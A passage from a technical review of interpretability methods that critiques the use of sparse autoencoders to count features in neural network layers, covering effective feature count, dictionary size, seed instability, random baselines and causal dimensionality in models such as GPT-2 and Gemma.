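| Two-class tasks | rose, up to 2 times the original value |
| Ten-class tasks | fell by up to 60%, especially in early layers |
| One hidden layer, 8 neurons or filters | fell for every number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 neurons or 64 filters | rose, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | fell by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18, deep layers | rose, up to 4 times the original value |

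They conclude that adversarial training adds features when the network has capacity to spare and removes them when it doesn't. The measurements are clearly inconsistent with a universal reduction, but the capacity explanation is less certain. The effect of task difficulty was significant in convolutional networks (p < 0.02) but not at the usual threshold in fully connected ones (p ≈ 0.09), and the trend in ResNet-18 comes from only four widths. The analysis also fits straight lines, although in some networks weak adversarial training raised F and strong training lowered it below its original value.

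Changes in scale could also have affected the results, since adversarial training may make a layer's activations larger or smaller. Because the SAEs all used λ = 0.1, a change of scale alone can change F, as in the example with two perpendicular features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) standardised each model's activations before training SAEs, because adversarial training had slightly changed their distribution. Bereska and colleagues do not describe standardising theirs.

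The other paper, whose title suggests the opposite conclusion, reports a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability in toy models trained at different sparsities. The two results are compatible, because superposition could make a network vulnerable even if adversarial training protects it in some other way. Shi and colleagues note that studies of adversarial training have used different proxies for the number of features and found different trends. They consider it an open question whether reducing overlap at a fixed width can make a network more robust without harming its performance.

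### Is F the number of neurons needed to avoid interference?

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and ψ > 1 as proof that features must interfere. They derive this from Shannon's source coding theorem, which concerns messages sent one at a time. If message i has probability $p_i$, the entropy is the lowest average number of bits per message that any code can achieve over a long sequence. Eight equally likely messages take 3 bits each, and F is 8 because there are eight of them. The theorem doesn't cover a layer that must represent several continuous values at once.

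The interpretation already fails for two features. Suppose two independent features vary continuously, and their shares of the total magnitude are 0.9 and 0.1. Then

$$F = \exp(-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 1.38$$

A linear code for these features needs two dimensions. If one neuron stores $x = a f_1 + b f_2$, then raising $f_1$ by b and lowering $f_2$ by a leaves x unchanged, so no decoder can recover both values. The code needs two dimensions however small the second share is, even with shares of 0.999 and 0.001, where F is only 1.01.

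Rounding 1.38 up to 2, since neurons come in whole numbers, gives the right count for one pair but not for ten copies of it. The 20 features then have an F of 13.8, which rounds up to 14 neurons. The layer needs 20, because a linear map from 20 independent values to 14 numbers always merges some combinations of values. The same problem affects the paper's illustration of a network with 1,000 features that needs only 50 effective ones because most are rarely active. A rare feature has a small share, but it still needs its own dimension in a code that keeps every feature separate.

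F can also be higher than the number of neurons needed to represent the features. In the earlier layer with three neurons and six features, F is 6, yet a ReLU decoder can read every feature from the three neurons without error.

The number of neurons needed depends on the decoder and on how many features are active together, and F does not measure either. If 100,000 features have equal shares, F is 100,000 whether one or 100 of them are active on each input. Ignoring constants, the expression for sparse optimisation, $k \ln(M/k)$, gives about 12 neurons in the first case and 691 in the second.

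F is better understood as a measure of how evenly an SAE spreads its activation over its latents. If we picked one unit of activation at random from the whole dataset, we would be uncertain which latent it belonged to. F is the number of latents with equal total activation that would give the same uncertainty. F can't exceed the number of latents that are ever active, so if F exceeds N, the SAE must use more than N latents. If those latents match distinct features, the layer has more features than neurons. An F below N doesn't rule out superposition.

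Adding a feature can lower F. Suppose ten latents each have a total activation of 1, so F is 10. The SAE then gains an eleventh latent with a total of 90, perhaps one that represents a massive activation. Its share is 0.9, each of the others now has a share of 0.01, and F drops to 1.74. This contradicts Bereska and colleagues, who list as an advantage of entropy that adding a feature with a positive share always raises the count. Entropy has this property only for equal shares, where 11 features give a higher count than 10.

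The count that Guo and colleagues use for toy models has a different weakness. It depends on the lengths of the feature directions, so it gives full weight to a rare feature with a long direction. F gives the same feature a small weight because the network seldom uses it. Their count is better for measuring how many features the layer can represent, and F is better for measuring how much the layer uses each one.

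### Rescaling the latents

F has another problem if the decoder directions can have any length. Multiply a latent's encoder weights and bias by a positive number c, and divide its decoder direction by c. The ReLU passes the factor through, so the latent's activation becomes c times larger. The latent's contribution to the reconstruction is the product of its activation and its direction, which doesn't change:

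$$(c z_i)\left(\frac{d_i}{c}\right) = z_i d_i$$

The two SAEs are equivalent descriptions of the layer, but they can have very different values of F. For two latents with equal totals, F is 2. Rescaling one of them with c = 9 changes the shares to 0.9 and 0.1, and F falls to 1.38. A researcher could give the 21,000 active latents in Pythia-70M any F from just above 1 to 21,000 by choosing c separately for each latent, without changing any reconstruction.

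Fixing every decoder direction at length 1 solves the problem, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that SAE implementations often do this. The alternative is to multiply each latent's total by the length of its decoder direction before computing the shares:

$$p_i = \frac{\lVert d_i \rVert \sum_n |z_{n,i}|}{\sum_j \lVert d_j \rVert \sum_n |z_{n,j}|}$$

The factors c and 1/c then cancel. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE latents to make language model fine-tuning more data-efficient, applies this correction when scoring the importance of latents. Its score is based on the average over inputs where the latent is active, so using the score in place of the shares in F would require changing that average to a total.

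The SAEs that Bereska and colleagues trained are partly protected, because their encoder and decoder share weights. Lengthening a latent's encoder weights also lengthens its decoder direction, which changes the reconstruction. However, tied weights don't make all the directions the same length, so the corrected shares could still differ from the originals. For the pretrained SAEs of Pythia-70M, the paper gives a formula that adds up activations without accounting for decoder lengths. Those values of F are meaningful only if the decoder directions have equal lengths.

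### Comparing networks instead of reading absolute counts

Bereska and colleagues advise readers to treat F as a proxy for a representation's complexity and use it to compare networks, not to read it as a literal count of features. They think its absolute value may be meaningful in very constrained settings such as the compiled programs, where F matched the width at which performance began to drop.

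Their main reason for caution is that F depends on the SAE. Different penalties, dictionary sizes or random seeds can give different counts for the same network. The SAE may split one feature over several latents, which raises F, or merge several features into one latent, which lowers it. Some latents may be artefacts that the network never uses, and some of the network's features may be missing from the SAE. A feature's magnitude may also be a poor measure of its importance to the network. The entropy treats every latent separately, so two latents that encode the same thing count twice. The method also misses features spread over several layers, because it examines one layer at a time.

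A good score on standard SAE tests doesn't remove this uncertainty. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions were kept close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests. They also report that some latents in Bal's synthetic tests had the correct direction but never activated when the matching feature was present. Such a latent adds nothing to F for that feature, even though its direction suggests that the SAE has found the feature.

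The researchers recommend using identical SAE settings for every network in a comparison. This removes some differences but doesn't guarantee equally good SAEs. The same penalty can suppress more features in a network with smaller activations, as the scale example showed, and the same dictionary size can be large enough for one network and too small for another. A comparison is more convincing if the SAEs also have similar reconstruction errors and the ranking of the networks stays the same when the settings change.

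Even if F could be compared reliably between two networks, it would show only how evenly each one uses its latents, so the networks could have the same F and no features in common. *SharedSAE* (2026) compares the latents themselves by training one dictionary for four language models. For each pair of models, it calculates each latent's share of each model's total activation and divides one model's share by the sum of the two. A result of 0.5 means that both models use the latent equally, and a result near 0 or 1 means that only one of them uses it. The four models used most of the shared latents about equally, while most latents in the baseline dictionaries had a result near 0 or 1 for at least one pair of models.

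## Why the count changes with the dictionary

The effective feature count F describes one sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the researcher chooses how many latents it has. If a layer has a definite number of features, F should stop rising once the SAE has enough latents to represent them all. Bereska and colleagues tested this on networks with 64 hidden neurons that had learned the three parity tasks. They used SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents (0.5 to 16 times the number of neurons) and sparsity penalties λ from 0.01 to 10.

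With λ at 0.1 or above, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01, F was still rising at the largest dictionary size. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues compare the rising count to the measured length of a coastline, which increases as the ruler gets shorter. They interpret the plateau as evidence that F measures the network's own structure, and the continued rise as arbitrary subdivision.

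### What a plateau shows

A plateau shows only that F is stable under one training objective. The stable value may not be the number of features, because the penalty affects which details get a latent.

Suppose a feature with value 1 always occurs with one of ten small details, each of size 0.04 and in its own perpendicular direction. An L1 penalty lowers every activation by λ/2, so a latent for a detail is active only if the detail is larger than λ/2. At λ = 0.1 this cutoff is 0.05, so only the main feature's latent is active. At λ = 0.01 the cutoff is 0.005, so all eleven latents are active on some inputs. If each detail has its own latent, the number of active latents for the same layer would level off at 1 or 11, depending on λ.

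The plateau therefore can't show which penalty is right. If a researcher chooses λ = 0.1 because the count levels off there, the plateau is not independent evidence for that count.

The loss also has no term for the number of latents. Replacing one latent with several that are never active together adds little or nothing to the penalty, so a larger dictionary can lower the loss without capturing any new features. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues (2025), whose data consisted of two round Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. The data had two true features, but a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two for every penalty up to about 7.

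### Splitting, absorption and composition

In a larger dictionary, several narrower latents may replace one broad latent. This is called feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite an example from Bricken and colleagues (2023). A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

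Splitting raises the count. If ten latents have equal total activation and one of them splits into three equal parts, the plain count rises from 10 to 12 and F rises from 10 to 11.2. The new latents may correspond to distinctions the network uses, as they might for base64, but they don't have to. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that a property with only two possible values was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no evident common meaning.

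Absorption happens when one feature always accompanies another, as beginning with S always accompanies the word "short". In the earlier example of two perpendicular features that are often active together, one latent pointing halfway between them lowered the L1 norm from 2 to 1.41. The latent for "short" can likewise represent both the word and its first letter, so training favours a latent for S that does not activate on "short".

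Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this case in Gemma-2-2B, according to Shi and colleagues. One latent detected words beginning with S fairly well but was inactive on "short". When the researchers set a latent specific to "short" to zero, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 logits (the scores a model assigns to possible outputs). No other latent had an effect as large as 0.5 logits. The effect disappeared when they removed the first-letter direction from the "short" latent.

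Splitting adds latents to the count, whereas absorption can remove one. Absorption's effect on F is less predictable, as two examples show. In both, every feature has value 1 and the directions are perpendicular.

| Features | Latents before and after absorption | F before and after |
|---|---|---|
| General feature on 110 inputs; one specific feature on 100 of them | 2 → 2 | 2.00 → 1.28 |
| General feature on 100 inputs; ten specific features on 10 each | 11 → 10 | 6.3 → 10 |

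In the first row, absorption leaves the general latent active on only ten inputs, so its share shrinks and F falls. In the second row, the specific latents cover all of the general feature's inputs and its latent dies. The plain count falls by one, but F rises because the remaining latents have equal shares. We therefore can't tell from a change in F which of the two processes caused it.

A large dictionary can also combine independent features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one per colour and one per shape, with two active on each input. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", with one active on each input. Both dictionaries describe the same inputs, but the sparsity penalty favours the larger one. With ten colours and ten shapes, the two counts would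 be 20 and 100.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning features that are unique, complete and indivisible. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. If larger SAEs only split the latents of smaller ones, every latent in a large SAE should resemble one in a small SAE.

One experiment inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent usually improved the reconstruction if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. A latent with a higher similarity to at least one of those directions usually made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already represented most of the same information.

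Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, using a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.7. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE had therefore missed some information entirely, so coarse latents are not the only reason a small dictionary's count can be too low. The cutoff is partly a choice, however, and the appropriate value for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B was 0.4.

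The latents in the larger dictionaries could also be split into smaller parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein, for example, from latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

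The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Many of the 2,304 latents also resembled latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. So one could count 49,152 units in this layer or describe much of their structure, though not all, with 2,304. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the meta-SAE was fitted to decoder weights, without testing which units the network itself uses.

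### Different seeds

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different latents if they start from different random weights. Early results suggested this was a minor problem. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed, and Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in one SAE had a close match in another of the same size.

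In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

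They then trained nine SAEs on the Pythia block. About 35% of the latents in each SAE, or about 11,500, had no shared counterpart in any of the other eight. Across all nine, about 103,000 latents appeared in only one SAE, more than three times the size of a single dictionary. Some of these had good explanations, so they can't all be dismissed as noise. A researcher who pooled the SAEs would get a much higher count than one who used a single SAE.

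The type of SAE explains part of the disagreement with the earlier results. Paulo and Belrose note that the earlier SAEs had fewer latents and used ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. In their own experiments, L1-trained SAEs agreed more across seeds, and agreement fell when the dictionary grew or when more latents were active.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared several SAE types:

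| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Longer training reduced the number of unstable latents in the TopK SAE, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off unstable latents affected the reconstruction less than switching off stable ones, even when they switched off four times as many unstable latents. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Since F gives rare latents little weight, it may vary less between seeds than the latents themselves do, so F could be stable even when the SAEs have found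 different latents.

Stability doesn't prove that a latent matches a feature of the network. Absorption lowers the penalty for any seed, so the same error could appear in every run. The ReLU SAEs in the table were the most stable but explained the least variance.

### Reproducible subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in a part of activation space that was similar in every SAE, regardless of seed. The effective rank of the unstable directions was 59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Some of this difference may arise because there were fewer unstable latents, since a smaller set of directions has a lower effective rank even if the directions are random. The shared subspace also isn't small, at 450–500 dimensions.

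A subspace can be reproducible across runs even when the latents within it are not. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this in a synthetic experiment with 100 features in 32 dimensions, eight of them active at a time. Eighty features had generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the first 80 almost every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the SAEs still found much of the plane's structure.

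All 20 were real features in this experiment, so discarding unstable latents would have made the count too low. Keeping every latent from every seed would have made it too high, because different runs divided the same plane in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results support this explanation for language models but do not prove that it applies to every unstable latent.

### Random baselines

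An SAE can also score well on common tests without learning its directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose decoder directions stay fixed at random values. The table gives the scores from one comparison, with a range where scores varied between kinds of random directions.

| Test | Trained SAE | Fixed random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.81 | 0.27–0.43 |
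| Probing with one latent | 0.77 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.87 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Causal editing | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The random directions explained much less variance but did almost as well at causal editing, which tests whether changing latents has the intended effect on the model. SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values also came close to fully trained ones on several tests. For automatic explanations, Shi and colleagues cite scores of 0.87 with random directions and 0.90 with trained ones.

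Some tests distinguish the two. Shi and colleagues cite one in which researchers controlled a specific circuit with a few latents, and random directions did markedly worse. Seed stability also differs between a trained model and a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though the latents could still get high explanation scores.

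These baselines matter because F can also be calculated for an SAE with random directions, which has latents, activations and shares too. A count above the layer width is therefore weak evidence of superposition unless other evidence shows that the latents match features. One could check this by calculating F for a random baseline with the same dictionary size and L0. If the baseline's F were similar to the SAE's, F would mostly reflect the SAE's settings.

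### A thousand animals with fifty attributes

Better training wouldn't solve the problem if the network itself uses several sets of features for the same activations. Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of a layer. The 50 perpendicular axes stand for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. Each animal's direction is a fixed combination of all 50 and has length 1, so a typical coefficient is about $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$.

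Some later parts of the network read the elephant direction in order to retrieve facts about elephants. Others read the furriness direction, for example to predict an allergic reaction. Both kinds of feature are single directions, and the network uses both. There are at least three reasonable counts:

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 50 | The directions needed to rebuild every activation |
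| 1,000 | The directions that describe each animal with one active feature |
| 1,050 | All the directions that later parts of the network read |

An SAE with enough latents would probably find the animals rather than the attributes, because the animal code has a smaller L1 norm. If the elephant feature has value 1, the L1 norm is 1 for the animal code and about 50 × 0.14 = 7 for the attribute code. If all the animals are equally common, F would be 1,000, while a covariance measure would give at most 50.

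No dictionary can give all 1,050 features their correct values at once. The elephant latent alone reconstructs the activation x, and so do the 50 attribute latents together. If all 51 were active at the values the network reads, the reconstruction would be 2x. Halving every value fixes the reconstruction, but then each value is half of what the network reads.

The dictionary might contain all 1,050 directions if attributes also occurred without animals, for instance if the network also used the size direction for houses. The count would then be 1,050, but the size latent would still be inactive for elephants, even though the network reads a large size from their activations. This is absorption again, caused by how the network represents animals.

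The activations alone don't determine whether it is better to describe the network in terms of attributes or animals, because both descriptions fit them exactly. One possible argument for counting only the 50 attributes as real features is that the model has no label for "elephant" apart from its attributes, so it can't represent an elephant and a rabbit with identical attributes as different animals. But the attribute description needs 50 connections to explain how one circuit recognises an elephant, while the animal description needs 1,000 to explain how another detects furriness.

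### Features with more than one dimension

In the animal example, every feature was a single direction. Some features seem to need more than one dimension, and an SAE can use any number of latents to cover them. Engels and colleagues (2025), as described by Shi and colleagues, found that GPT-2 small arranges days, months and years in circles, and that Mistral 7B does so for days and months. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they transferred only the circular part of the activations from one input to another, which reproduced most of the effect of transferring the whole layer.

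The circle of months could be a single two-dimensional feature or twelve one-dimensional ones. Prieto and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

A simple calculation shows why there is no natural limit to the number of latents an SAE can use for a circle. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the SAE represents each point with the nearest of D evenly spaced latents.

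| Latents | Share of squared length left unexplained | F |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.7% | 6 |
| 12 | 2.3% | 12 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 24 |
| 48 | 0.1% | 48 |

Each doubling cuts the error by a factor of about four and doubles F. Four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, would reconstruct every point exactly, but two would usually be active at once. The average L1 norm of the activations would then be 1.27, compared with about 1 when a single latent is active. At λ = 0.1, ignoring the shrinkage of activations, the loss is about 0.127 with four latents and 0.101 with 48, so the objective favours more latents even though the data are only a circle.

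Language model SAEs show a similar pattern. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tested five SAE architectures on Llama-3.1-8B. For each curved concept, such as years, they measured how much of the variation the latents explained as more were added. The explained variance kept rising well after the latents outnumbered the curve's dimensions. Individual latents covered parts of the curve. Most dictionaries represented years with some latents for decades and others for the final digit.

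Grouping these latents before counting them would help, but the right grouping is hard to find. In Llama-3.1-8B, statistics on which latents were active together separated the latents for colours, days and temperatures, but the cosine between decoder directions did not. A researcher would still have to decide whether each group is one feature.

### Variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained

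F covers only what the SAE reconstructs. In the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, three SAEs of different sizes each explained at least 65% of the variance, which could leave up to a third outside the count. Shi and colleagues also report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

$$\text{unexplained fraction} = 0.186 + 2.708\, D^{-0.317}$$

The formula gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. It never falls below 18.6%, but that limit is an extrapolation beyond the tested sizes.

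The variance an SAE leaves unexplained may come from features too rare for it to learn, dense structure that would take many active features to represent, or the SAE's own errors, such as shrinkage from an L1 penalty. The amount of unexplained variance doesn't show how much comes from each source. For example, 20% of the variance could come from one direction that is active on every input or from 100,000 rare features that contribute 0.0002% each.

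Engels and colleagues found that the part of the activation an SAE leaves unexplained is partly predictable. A linear function of the activation predicted 70–95% of the variation in the squared size of this error, but it predicted the error's direction less well. Large and small SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens. The errors are therefore systematic, but they may not consist of features.

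Gao and colleagues (2025) found that the error for GPT-2 small fell roughly as $D^{-0.26}$, while the error for Gaussian data of the same dimension, which have no sparse features, fell as $D^{-0.04}$. Doubling the dictionary would reduce the error by about 16% for GPT-2 small and 3% for the Gaussian data. If part of a layer's activations resembled Gaussian noise, even a huge dictionary would leave most of that part unexplained. The remaining error would then be a poor measure of how many features were missing.

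### Choosing the dictionary with the shortest description

If reconstruction and sparsity can't determine the dictionary's size, we need another criterion. One option is minimum description length, which selects the description that takes the fewest bits in total. Ayonrinde and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to SAEs by treating the latents as a code for the activations. Bereska and colleagues present F as an extension of that work, but F doesn't select a dictionary.

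Description length, unlike an L1 penalty, includes the bits needed to identify which latents are active. Identifying one active latent among $D$ takes about $\log_2 D$ bits, so each active latent adds more bits in a larger dictionary. Storing the dictionary's directions also takes bits.

In the example of three colours and three shapes, the better dictionary depends on what the code assumes about how features occur together. Naming any two of six latents takes $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$ bits per input, and naming one of the nine combinations takes 3.2. With this simple code, the nine-latent dictionary is better if there are enough inputs for the bits saved to exceed the bits needed to store three extra directions. But a code that assumes one colour and one shape per input needs only 3.2 bits with six latents too, so the six-latent dictionary is better because it stores fewer directions.

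The published figures for Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs allow a rough calculation for a real layer. The calculation assumes that each active latent takes $\log_2 D$ bits to identify and 8 bits for its value, and that the remaining error resembles Gaussian noise spread evenly over the 768 dimensions. Halving the squared error then saves half a bit per dimension, or 384 bits per input.

| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Bits per input relative to 768 latents |
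|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | −1 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | −46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | −68 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | −21 |

The calculation leaves out the bits needed to store the dictionary, which would add under 2 bits per input if spread over the 300 million training tokens. The description is shortest with 49,152 latents. With 98,304, the total length rises even though the error is still falling, but most of the increase comes from that SAE's slightly higher L0, which could be an accident of training. The assumed precision matters even more. With 32 bits for each value instead of 8, the smallest of these dictionaries, with only 768 latents, would give the shortest description.

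## Counting only the features that affect the output

Reconstruction error, sparsity and description length all depend on the activations alone, so a latent can score well on them without affecting the rest of the network. A stricter count would include only features whose values affect the network's output.

### Readable features and features the network uses

Suppose a layer has two independent neurons with variances 0.01 and 1, and the network's only output equals the first neuron. A probe can read both neurons perfectly, but changing the second doesn't affect the output, even though it accounts for 99% of the variance. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) use a similar example to prove that the directions with the largest average effect on the output can hold an arbitrarily small share of the variance.

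A probe shows only that a feature is present. To show that the network uses the feature, researchers have to change its value and measure how the output changes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the effect that a probe implies for a latent with the effect of switching the latent off. In 11–24% of cases, the two had opposite signs. The probe implied almost no effect for some other latents that did affect the output, usually because they were never active at the final token, the only one the probe read.

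### Causal dimensionality

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, propose a measure of how many directions in a layer affect the output. It starts from the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the layer's N activations on input x. In a language model the outputs are the logits, one per vocabulary token. A small change v in the activations changes the logits by about J(x)v, and the average squared size of this change depends on the matrix

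$$\Sigma_J = \mathbb{E}\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\right]$$

The causal dimensionality κ is the effective rank of this matrix. Like the effective rank of the covariance, κ can't exceed N, because the matrix is N by N.

Sarkar and Deka also state that κ can't exceed the number of outputs, but this is wrong. Suppose two independent neurons have mean 0 and variance 1, and the only output is their product, $x_1x_2$. The Jacobian is $(x_2, x_1)$, so

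$$\Sigma_J = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbb{E}[x_2^2] & \mathbb{E}[x_1x_2] \\ \mathbb{E}[x_1x_2] & \mathbb{E}[x_1^2] \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and κ is 2. The error is harmless for language models, which have far more logits than neurons in a layer. But the example also shows that a high κ doesn't mean that each input uses many directions. On any one input, the output responds to a single direction, which changes from input to input.

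Causal dimensionality also fails to count features in superposition. In the pentagon example, the toy model rebuilds five features from two neurons, so each feature affects its own output. When only feature i is active, the Jacobian has one non-zero row, $w_i$. Averaging over the five features gives a multiple of the identity matrix, so κ is 2.

### Attribution patching

Sarkar and Deka never compute $\Sigma_J$, because an exact calculation would take about 2,300 backward passes per input. They instead try to estimate κ by counting the SAE latents that affect the output. However, $\Sigma_J$ can be estimated with fewer backward passes. If r is a vector of independent random signs, one per logit, a single backward pass gives $J^\top r$, and the average of $J^\top r r^\top J$ over the random signs is $J^\top J$.

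The direct way to measure a latent's effect is to change its value and run the rest of the network again, but this takes a separate run for every latent. Attribution patching approximates the effect by multiplying the latent's value by the gradient of a loss, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all latents. The score of latent i is

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|z_i \,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}\right|\,\right]$$

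The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the output probabilities differ from the original ones. A latent with value 2 and gradient 0.03 on some input contributes 0.06 to the average.

In a test on 1,000 latents, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact patching, and above 0.95 among the top 5%. They agreed less well with the effects of ablation, with a correlation of 0.36 for setting latents to zero and 0.19 for setting them to their mean. The 0.19 is not clearly different from zero.

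Sarkar and Deka call a latent causally active if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so that 2% of the latents in their smallest SAE exceeded it, and used the same value for larger SAEs.

### The sweep on Gemma-2-2B

They applied this method to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 activations, using 200 texts and seven SAEs with about the same L0. From the smallest SAE to the largest, the number of firing latents (those active more than once per 10,000 tokens) rose from 15,973 to 249,566, a factor of 15.6. The number of causally active latents rose by a factor of only 4.35.

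| Latents in the SAE | Causally active | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | excluded |
| 32,768 | 240 | excluded |
| 65,536 | 171 | excluded |
| 131,072 | 532 | 275 |
| 262,144 | 488 | 512 |
| 524,288 | 763 | 892 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 1,385 |

Sarkar and Deka expect the count n to level off at κ as the number of latents D grows. They fitted the curve

$$n(D) = \kappa\left(1 - e^{-D/\tau}\right)$$

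to the last four points, which gave κ ≈ 1,990 and τ ≈ 881,000. Since 1,990 is 86% of the layer's width, they conclude that the layer uses most of its dimensions causally.

The measurements show no levelling off. On the fitted curve, each doubling of the dictionary multiplies the count by a smaller factor than the last: 1.86, then 1.74, then 1.55. The measured factors increase instead, from 0.92 to 1.56 to 1.87.

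The limit is also very uncertain, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 545 to 5,130. The lower end is 24% of the layer's width, and the upper end is more than twice the width, which is impossible for κ. Because the width is a known constant, the ratio of the limit to the width is as uncertain as the limit itself. Sarkar and Deka treat their estimate of 1,990 as an order of magnitude but consider the ratio robust, because a second type of curve gave a ratio of 77%.

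### Checks on the count

The starting value of 328 is 2% of 16,384 by construction, so it isn't a measurement. The same is true of the 328 causally active latents in the larger model Gemma-2-9B, because its SAE also had 16,384 latents and Sarkar and Deka set a new threshold at the top 2%. They acknowledge this and offer a better test. They applied the 9B threshold to the 2B scores and counted 336 latents, which suggests the scores are similarly distributed in the two models. However, the 9B threshold is 12.5 times the one in the width sweep, and a higher threshold can't raise the count. The 2B scores in the two experiments must therefore be on different scales, which the paper doesn't explain.

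The growth of the count also depends on the threshold:

| Threshold relative to the original | Growth from smallest to largest SAE |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.4 times |
| 0.3 | 12.3 times |
| 1 | 4.35 times |
| 3 | 3.1 times |
| 10 | 4.4 times |

At the lowest threshold, the number of causally active latents grew faster than the number of firing ones. Before the experiment, the researchers had set a test requiring growth below 10 times at four or more of the five thresholds, and they report that it failed. They argue that signal and noise can't be separated at low thresholds. An appendix reports growth of only 4.0–4.7 times for thresholds from a quarter to four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the growth of 12.3 times at a threshold of 0.3.

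In another sweep, which didn't hold L0 constant, the count rose from 328 to 28,801. Sarkar and Deka attribute the increase to higher L0 in the larger SAEs and rely on the matched sweep. Matching L0 removes one difference between the SAEs, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found with toy data that the correct L0 can depend on the dictionary's size. The count for the largest SAE therefore varies about twentyfold with L0, and the correct L0 is unknown.

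Two further controls showed that the count can be high even when the latents don't match learned features. Replacing the smallest SAE's encoder with a random one raised the count from 328 to 3,040, because nearly every latent became active. Replacing the decoder with random directions lowered the count only from 328 to 225.

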